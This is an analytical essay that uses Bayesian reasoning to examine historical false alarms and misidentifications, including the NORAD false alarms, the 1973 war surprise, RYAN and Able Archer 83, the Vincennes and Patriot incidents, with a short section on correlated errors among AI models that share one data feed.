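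On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, its crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD had installed a software fix to catch a repeat, but it did not catch this one in time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, puts it below that level, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

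Hart and Goldwater thought that these alarms had brought the United States nowhere near starting a nuclear war, and that sending the crews to their bombers was prudent because the aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was more worried, because officers might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A test would have been especially confusing, because the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed false ones. To rule out such a coincidence, an officer has to check whether the two sources agree on the number and origin of the missiles.

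The precautions could also have alarmed the other side. After the 1979 incident, Secretary of State Vance passed Carter a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" (Vance, 1979). In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning system and react. A US defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

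### What the investigators blamed, and what NORAD changed

Engineers identified the faulty part as a 46-cent chip, though Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. GAO blamed faulty procedures for the 1979 alarm and too few software checks on outgoing messages for those of 1980. This diagnosis is more useful than blaming the chip, because some chip will always fail, and a wrong digit looked like an attack only because of how the test message was designed.

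NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- NORAD moved software testing to a separate $16 million site. It had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.
- The test message no longer looked like an attack warning.
- New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- A new display at NORAD showed what it was sending to the other posts, which its officers had previously had no way of seeing.
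- SAC's duty officer, who used to alert the crews on any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.
- The command posts kept a voice line open to one another.

The first three changes made false data less likely. The others made it easier to recognise, which mattered because the faults continued. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the system still reported false events.

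The officers had handled the false data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of the error.

### What a second source is worth

Bayes' rule shows why the direct sensor data counted for so much and a second screen for so little. After a first alarm, the likelihood ratio of a second one is:

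**chance of the second alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the second alarm if there is no attack**

Analysts must estimate both chances given that the first alarm has already sounded. The invented system from earlier detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, one alarm raises the probability of attack to 0.94%.

If a second system that fails independently also shows an attack, its ratio is 95, the same as the first system's, and the probability rises from 0.94% to 47%. Another display fed by the same computer will show an attack whenever the first one does, whether or not the attack is real, so its ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and the probability stays at 0.94%.

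Most pairs of sources are only partly independent. Let *s* be the share of the first system's false alarms whose cause also sets off the second. When the first system gives a false alarm, the second does too with probability *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01. Suppose that the two still detect real attacks independently.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm | Probability of attack after both alarms |
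|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 47% |
| 1% | 48 | 31% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.8% |
| Two displays, one computer | 1 | 0.94% |

If just one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both systems, the second alarm is worth roughly half as much as evidence. Otherwise independent systems seldom err together, so even a rare shared fault accounts for about half of their joint errors. Improving the second system cannot fix this. If 10% of false alarms have a common cause, the second alarm can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 10, even if the second system makes no errors of its own.

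By the same reasoning, the sensors' silence in 1979 and 1980 was evidence against an attack. A sensor of this quality stays silent in 5% of attacks and on 99% of occasions without one, so silence is about 1/20 as likely during an attack as without one (0.05 ÷ 0.99). For two silent sensors that fail independently, the ratio is about 1/400. But silence is evidence only if the sensor is working and should have detected any attack by then. The American satellites should have detected one almost immediately.

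### Several AI models, one feed

The same arithmetic applies when a staff asks several AI models for a second opinion. Agahi writes that the Pentagon wants AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five models read one such combined feed. Each detects 95% of attacks and, when the feed is sound, wrongly reports an attack 1% of the time, independently of the others. One time in 1,000, the feed contains a false attack, and all five models report it.

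All five models report an attack. An officer who treats them as five independent witnesses multiplies 95 by itself five times and concludes that the odds of an attack are about 774,000 to 1. The correct calculation is different:

- If there is an attack, all five report it with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774.
- If there is no attack, all five report one with probability of about 0.001, almost entirely because of the false feed.
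- The likelihood ratio is 0.774 ÷ 0.001 = 774, and the probability of attack is about 7%.

If only two models had agreed, the probability would have been nearly the same, about 8%. Adding a second model reduces the risk from the first one's misreadings, but a third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing because the main remaining source of error is the feed. A single radar of the same quality whose data does not pass through the feed would be far more informative. If it also detected an attack, the probability would rise from 7% to 88%. If it detected nothing when missiles should have been visible to it, the probability would fall to 0.4%.

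Real models are also unlikely to misread a sound feed independently of each other, although the example assumes they do. Two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake about the same picture, and a model that reads another's summary inherits its errors. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two models give different answers to the same question about the same feed, at least one is wrong. The different numbers at SAC and the Pentagon likewise showed that something was wrong with the messages.

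Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings. The sensors were working during the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, so such a tool would have found nothing wrong. To catch the errors, it would have had to compare the sensors' readings with the numbers on the officers' screens.

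## Israel's surprise in 1973 and the Soviet war-forecasting programme RYAN

Comparing sensors helps an officer decide whether missiles or tanks are there, but not what an opponent means to do with them. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence could see large Egyptian and Syrian armies at the borders and still thought an attack very unlikely. Both countries then attacked on the same afternoon. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake and hunted for signs of an American nuclear attack that the United States was not planning. Both services had context for interpreting what they saw. Petrov's ideas about how the Americans would start a war helped him doubt a false alarm, but such ideas can also cause errors.

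### Why Israel expected no war

After the war, the Israeli government appointed a commission of inquiry chaired by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. *Agranat Committee* (Israel Ministry of Defense Archives) lists the other members as a second judge, the state comptroller and two reserve generals. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) put much of the blame on an assumption known as "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not have such an air force, so the assumption implied that neither country would attack.

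This was a reasonable theory, and the arrival of the right aircraft would have overturned it, but almost no other evidence could count against it. The commission found that the conception had become obsolete by 1973 and that Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, and his research staff held on to it anyway.

Zeira had also promised the army that he could always warn of an all-out war in time to call up the reserves. The army relied on this promise so heavily that it had no detailed plan for holding off attacks on both fronts with its regular forces alone. Everyone else took Zeira's silence as evidence that no war was coming.

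There were several contrary signs:

- The forces along both fronts were larger than ever before, and their deployment towards the front lines was also without precedent.
- Soviet families left Egypt and Syria shortly before the war. In a letter described in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Agranat faulted Zeira for not fully disclosing what he knew about this.
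- On 1 and 3 October a lieutenant in Southern Command, Benjamin Siman Tov, gave his superior documents that pointed to war. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* cites them as an example of the evidence that intelligence officers ignored.
- Another intelligence officer warned that Syria would attack, and got a reprimand for it, as Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

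Military Intelligence explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. Egypt had held similar exercises before. According to Ynet, the chief of staff, David Elazar, testified that Military Intelligence knew what such a drill looked like and was certain this one would not turn into a war. In its summary on 5 October, Military Intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, Zeira reported that the enemy would attack at 18:00, but the attack came at about 14:00.

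The exercise was a good cover. Two days before the war, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know that they were about to fight, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli agent who asked one of them would probably have been told, honestly, that this was an exercise. If 93% of officers would give that answer before a real war and all of them would give it before a real exercise, its likelihood ratio is 0.93, and it barely changes the odds of war.

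### What it costs to explain a sign away

An analyst can find a harmless explanation for nearly any single sign. What matters is the sign's likelihood ratio. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- The prior odds of war are 1 to 50, a probability of 2%.
- A build-up of this size is three times as probable before a war as before an exercise. The odds rise to 3 to 50, or 5.7%.
- The departure of the Soviet families is twelve times as probable before a war. The odds rise to 36 to 50, or 42%.

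An analyst who calls the build-up an exercise and then finds another innocent reason for the departures has in effect given both signs a likelihood ratio of 1. The analyst's estimate therefore stays at 2%, and explaining away later signs in the same way will keep it there.

The belief also reduced the evidence available. The Agranat Commission criticised Zeira for not using other available measures that might have revealed more, and an officer who sees a colleague reprimanded for a warning has a reason to withhold his own. No one outside Military Intelligence could offer a second opinion, because no other Israeli body assessed intelligence. When the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister all expected peace, they were repeating the same assessment.

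The commission recommended removing Zeira, his research chief and Elazar. It thought Elazar should have proposed a partial call-up of reserves at the start of the week and an extensive one on 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. In its view, he did not need to believe that war was likely in order to prepare for it.

The war was harder to predict than it looks in hindsight, because an agency that forecasts "no war" every week will nearly always be right. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the inquiry concentrated on officers, spared the politicians and left out diplomacy, including Prime Minister Golda Meir's secret contacts with the Nixon administration. This criticism matters a good deal for deciding who deserved the blame, but less for understanding the intelligence error, which the officers'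 own assessments document.

### A computer that measured Soviet weakness

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran RYAN to get early warning of an American first strike. The name is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", and American documents often call the programme VRYAN, adding a letter for "surprise". Most of the available figures come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by a panel that advises the White House on intelligence. The US government declassified most of it in 2015.

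RYAN included a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and put into service in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet specialists thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners sent classified figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

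| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB treated this measure of strength as a measure of danger because its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. The computer did not test that assumption, so a few bad years for the Soviet economy could make an attack look more likely even if American plans had not changed.

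The model may well have been right about Soviet weakness. American analysts later ran their own simulation, from which the board concluded that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans needed. Although vulnerability is a good reason to worry about an attack, it is poor evidence that one is coming.

The Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results every month. Most of its top members had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a number from a computer appealed to them. The board could not establish how much the number influenced them, and found no sign that they had tied any military plan to it.

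### Blood donors and slaughterhouses

The other part of RYAN was a search for clues abroad. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and Soviet leader from late 1982, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB sent its foreign offices lists of things to watch. Some were sensible, such as the president's airborne command post and the plans for who would succeed him. Odder ones included flows of gold on Wall Street, the movement of fine jewellery and paintings, and later banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

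Officers in the London office who worked on these reports did not believe that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. They also suspected that the office was partly to blame for Moscow's mistake, because it had been sending alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. In March 1984 the office sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The office also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on Moscow's list of warning signs, and Moscow singled out that report for praise. The cables usually named no source, so a reader in Moscow could not tell a spy's report from a newspaper cutting.

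The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which frightened leaders demanded reports that frightened them further. Moscow's own request had prompted the cables, so even dozens of them from several countries were not independent confirmation, though they might look like it.

Reporting only the signs that appear is enough to produce this effect, even if every report is accurate. As an invented example, suppose an office watches 100 unrelated indicators. Each has a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight and a 20% chance in a fortnight when the enemy is preparing to attack. In one fortnight, the office finds ten.

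- Each indicator that appears has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. Ten of them multiply to 1,024, which looks overwhelming.
- Each indicator that fails to appear has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.9. Ninety of them multiply to about 1/40,000.
- Together they give about 1/39, which is fairly strong evidence that no attack is coming.

An ordinary fortnight should produce ten indicators, but someone in Moscow who saw only those ten would conclude that the fortnight was unusual. From February 1983 the KGB required its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. This was an improvement, but the London office often failed to send the reports.

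Scholars disagree about how much of this was working by late 1983. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues from East European archives that RYAN was nowhere near operational at the time. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes a similar doubt from East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, who remarked that Soviet computer projects risked never being implemented. The board's dates give Miles some support. The score of 45, the newspaper cable and the praise for the blood donor report all date from 1984, so they cannot explain what Soviet forces did in November 1983.

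### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, describes the scenario, a fictional war that began in Yemen and spread until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO responded with simulated nuclear strikes.

That year's exercise had some new features. Headquarters moved its imaginary forces through every stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had kept them at one level, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones and colleagues add that Able Archer was part of a larger series of manoeuvres, in which 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. In February, the KGB had told its offices that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably a stage of immediate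 preparation for an attack. An exercise in releasing nuclear weapons includes such consultations, so the KGB could not use this indicator to tell the exercise from real preparation for an attack.

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and for a week commanders stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The pause began on 4 November, before Able Archer started, so it was not a response to the exercise. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a reposted letter from the journal *Survival*, corrects an account that had the exercise begin on 2 November. The board thought Soviet intelligence had expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the Soviets later unloaded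 their bombs and cancelled the alert.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their warnings were propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the agencies had defended this view by explaining away facts that did not fit it. The Agranat Commission had made the same criticism of Zeira. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of the worry hard to gauge. It concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

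Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. He traces most of the evidence to the memories of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out links RYAN to Able Archer. Soviet leaders' memoirs do not mention the exercise, although many describe the downing of the Korean airliner that September as a grave crisis. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one.

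Both arguments have a weakness. The board acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, then questioned whether it would have detected them. That doubt may be fair, but it also lets the board dismiss the lack of detected preparations as evidence against the scare. Miles relies on the sources not mentioning a scare, while the KGB's archives remain closed. The memoirs are better evidence about the top leaders, who would probably have remembered a week when they expected nuclear war, than about the air force commanders.

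The unusual alert is well documented. There is much less evidence that the Politburo expected an attack, and I know of no evidence on either side that anyone was about to order a launch.

Perroots did not have to settle any of this. The board recommended that analysts weigh each explanation by both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1983 the alert might have been a show of force or a sign of real fear. Leaving forces as they were would have done little harm if it was a show, while matching the alert could have been disastrous if the fear was real. In 1973 the same reasoning favoured calling up reserves.

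### Naming beforehand what would change one's mind

Egypt used an exercise as cover for its attack in 1973, whereas NATO's Able Archer was only an exercise. The Soviet Union had good reason to suspect an attack, having used exercises to move troops into position before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Assuming either that exercises are harmless or that they are cover for attacks is little use without an observation that would differ between an exercise and an attack. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around Able Archer, probably to see whether American naval forces were moving forward. This was a proper test, because the crews might or might not have found the ships there.

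By Bayes' rule, if seeing a sign would raise the probability of war, then looking properly and not seeing it must lower that probability. In the 1973 example, the build-up had brought the probability of war to 5.7%. If Soviet families leave before 60% of wars and during 5% of exercises, which gives the ratio of 12 used there, their departure raises the probability to 42% and their staying lowers it to 2.5%. An analyst who would answer 5.7% in both cases is not treating the families' movements as evidence. One who would answer 42% in both cases, because a clever enemy would keep the families in place, has a belief that no observation can change.

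People rarely notice afterwards that they have done this, because by then an explanation is easy to find. The remedy is to write down in advance which signs would raise or lower the estimate, and roughly by how much. In December 1983, a CIA review panel similarly recommended listing future developments that would change an estimate's main judgements, but the 1984 estimates included hardly any.

A list of signs is not enough by itself. RYAN's lists were long but consisted of signs that would raise the alarm, many of them common in peacetime. The surviving instructions set out nothing that would lower the alarm. An opponent who guesses what is on a list can also hide or fake those signs, as Egypt did with its exercise. The most useful entries are therefore preparations that an attacker would find hard to skip and that an exercise does not need.

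Even belief in RYAN eventually weakened, as the attack that Moscow had expected for more than two years did not come. In January 1985, the acting head of the London office asked a senior friend at headquarters about the programme, and the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive".

### Counting politics twice

People who receive a model's answer usually want to adjust it for the political situation. Whether they should depends on which facts the model already includes. RYAN's score included political factors, so a Politburo member who saw the score of 45 and then became more worried because relations with Washington were bad may have counted some of the same facts twice.

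The error can make war seem either too likely or too unlikely. Suppose a model starts from prior odds of war of 1 to 20 and multiplies them by 10 for troop movements. It then multiplies by 0.2 if politics are calm, or by 5 if they are tense. An officer who does not know that the model has already included politics applies the political factor a second time.

| Political situation | Model's answer | After the officer counts politics again |
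|---|---|---|
| Calm (ratio 0.2) | 9.1% | 2% |
| Tense (ratio 5) | 71% | 93% |

In the calm case, the officer would probably feel prudent for having dismissed the machine's estimate as alarmist, but would have cut a sound estimate to less than a quarter.

If the model had looked only at troop movements, the officer's adjustment would have been correct and necessary. It would also be correct to adjust for something the model could not have known, such as a message from the other government that arrived after its last update. Sometimes an officer knows that the model has counted politics but thinks it has done so badly, as a critic of RYAN might have said of weights drawn from the Second World War. In that case the officer should replace the model's factor instead of adding another:

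**corrected odds = model's odds × (officer's ratio ÷ model's ratio)**

If the officer thinks the ratio for calm politics should be 0.1 instead of the model's 0.2, the odds halve and the probability falls from 9.1% to 4.8%.

All this requires knowing what went into the model and how much weight each input had. The board never learned which items went into RYAN's score. A modern system that draws on years of news reports and diplomatic cables is even harder to adjust, because politics may affect its answer without appearing as a separate factor. One practical check is to run the system again without the political material and see how much its answer changes.

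## USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews may have only a minute or two to decide whether an approaching object is an attacker, whereas the intelligence analysts who misjudged their opponents in 1973 and 1983 had weeks. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board, although the ship's radar had tracked the plane accurately. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets that its computers had wrongly labelled as missiles. Both systems gave their crews data and labels to accept or reject, though neither was AI in today's sense.

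### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military shared with civilian airlines. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. The ship recorded its computer data on tape, so the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares that data with what the crew reported and later remembered.

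| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the computers (feet) | What happened on board |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | – | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14, a fighter that Iran flew |
| 29 | 7,000 | At about this point an officer jumps up and suggests an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge it |
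| 20 | 10,000 | The captain had planned to fire at this distance, but waits |
| 15 | 11,000 | Soon afterwards, the tactical information coordinator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 12 | 12,370 | The identification supervisor later remembers 7,800 feet and descending |
| 10 | 12,950 | The ship fires two missiles |
| 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The military code was also a mistake. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while any aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code throughout, and the ship's main computers never held any other code for it.

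The identification supervisor, however, had a separate indicator that showed replies from whatever area he pointed it at. He selected the aircraft as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the indicator stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II code, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

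The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. That should have made an F-14 less likely, but the coordinator remained convinced it was one. Another crew member then typed "F-14" next to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens in front of the captain. Anyone looking at the screens could now mistake a colleague's guess for the system's conclusion. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on individual consoles.

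### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write in their 2024 study of automation bias that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew failed to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the claim as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The Department of Defense report confirms that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it. The radar could not measure an aircraft's size. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A Mode III code could not prove that an aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used such codes and sometimes followed civilian routes. The data were consistent with an airliner, but a person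 still had to infer that it was one.

The Vincennes crew misread some of the data and did not look at the rest. They had no correct answer from the machine to reject, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, for which the remedy would be to teach crews to trust the machine more. Obeying every display would not have helped, since one of them had shown a military code. But Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the main computers.

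### Why the crew believed in a diving fighter

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. These facts justified a higher prior probability of attack, but they did not change the altitude shown on the consoles.

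A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the navy's medical corps helped Fogarty explain the false reports. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Stress made this more likely. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep its one working gun on the gunboats, books and equipment were falling off the consoles, and the coordinator was eventually shouting his reports. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have read out the shrinking distance and his listeners took it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

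Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. Some remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

A hypothetical example shows how much this kind of error can matter. Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 4, and an attacker is five times as likely as an airliner to descend and one fifth as likely to climb.

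- After a report of a descent, the odds are 5 to 4, a probability of 56%.
- After a report of a climb, they are 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%.

An officer who hears "descending" because he expects an attack has counted his expectation twice.

American commanders disagreed about whether the false altitude determined Captain Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe thought this unlikely, because the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not answered its warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because he had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter, so he was still willing to let evidence change his mind.

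Correct information about civilian flights was available, but the crew gave it too little weight. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 but left at 10:17, and the next civilian departure was not until 12:40. The identification supervisor checked the timetable when the aircraft appeared. If nobody had seen Flight 655 leave on time, a late departure was an obvious explanation. Rogers was also suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air route, but the route was 20 miles wide and the large screen showed it as a single line.

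The airliner's failure to answer the ship's radio warnings was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. The pilot was climbing and talking to air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Several of the warnings on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". A busy airline pilot might well have stayed silent, just as an attacker would. American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, only two of them to airliners, so their crews had little experience of how airline pilots responded.

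USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked the aircraft, and its captain correctly judged it no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight. The released timeline includes no message from the Sides passing this on to the Vincennes. Comparing the two crews is a little unfair, because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides crew gave their evidence after everyone knew it was a passenger flight.

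The false account still went up the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### How two jets became missiles

The Patriot crews' main task in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as Patriot's.

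On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot system identified it as a missile. The system's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered a transponder query. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its transponder had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the crew had received no warning.

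The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. A transponder query got no answer, so they fired, and both British airmen died. The missing reply was already one of the reasons for the computer's label, so the query was not an independent check on it, though it may have looked like one.

The battery also lacked other sources of information. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it communicated with headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer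 would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

American investigators gave a narrower explanation, blaming the failed transponder and concluding that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings can both be true, since the British inquiry mostly criticized the procedures.

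On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke the standard launch procedures, but the published summary of the inquiry did not explain how. The public record is too thin to establish exactly what these crews saw or how long they had.

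### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

These figures allow a rough version of Bayes' rule with real numbers:

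- The prior odds that an object was a missile and not a friendly aircraft were 9 to 41,000.
- The crews fired at every one of the nine missiles and at 2 of the 41,000 flights. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (2 ÷ 41,000) = 20,500.
- The posterior odds are 9 to 2, or 82%.

Two of these eleven targets were friendly, even though Patriot made a mistake on only one friendly flight in 20,500, because friendly flights were so common. The calculation is crude because many flights never came near a Patriot battery, and several batteries may have tracked others. It also mixes two labels. According to the board's summary, the computers classified one of the two jets, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The "ballistic missile" label was right for nine of the ten targets that received it. The summary mentions no real anti-radiation missiles, so a crew could learn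 very little from Patriot's success against ballistic missiles about whether to believe the label on the Tornado.

The board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises. The more often friendly transponders fail, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

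### Two services, two habits

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. The two systems can do much the same things. In their most automatic modes, both fire unless a person stops them. Both can also identify a threat and let a person decide whether to fire.

Army guidance from 2002 made fully automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and the decision was formally made by a person, who confirmed the wrong target without adding any judgement to the computer's.

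The Navy preferred people to make the identification. Several sailors and officers would assess a radar contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that transponder equipment could fail, but it also instructed crews that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Giving people the decision did not make the Navy's practice more cautious. The Vincennes crew had likewise started from "assumed enemy", and Patriot's computer counted a missing reply towards its label of "missile", so in both services a friendly aircraft or airliner that did not reply could be mistaken for an attacker.

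The manual dates from three years after Flight 655, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Navy trained its crews in 1988. The Fogarty inquiry does show that Rogers relied on his people more than on the displays. He seldom read the console data himself because he thought his operators were better at it. The air warfare officer, who advised him, also trusted the operators and did not check the altitude on his own console, so nobody checked the altitude they reported.

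Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the Pentagon and its contractors developed the software, which he considers central to why it raised the risk of an accident in both cases. There is evidence for this view too, since the Navy had bought large screens that did not show altitude and an indicator that did not follow the selected aircraft, and the Army had a computer whose criteria were too broad. Better training could have reduced the errors, but crews would still have had to work around the design every time.

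The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a similar accident in December 2024. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew mistook for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Both airmen ejected, and a second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's system for reading transponders had failed, and the sailors on watch did not know.

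### What would have helped each crew

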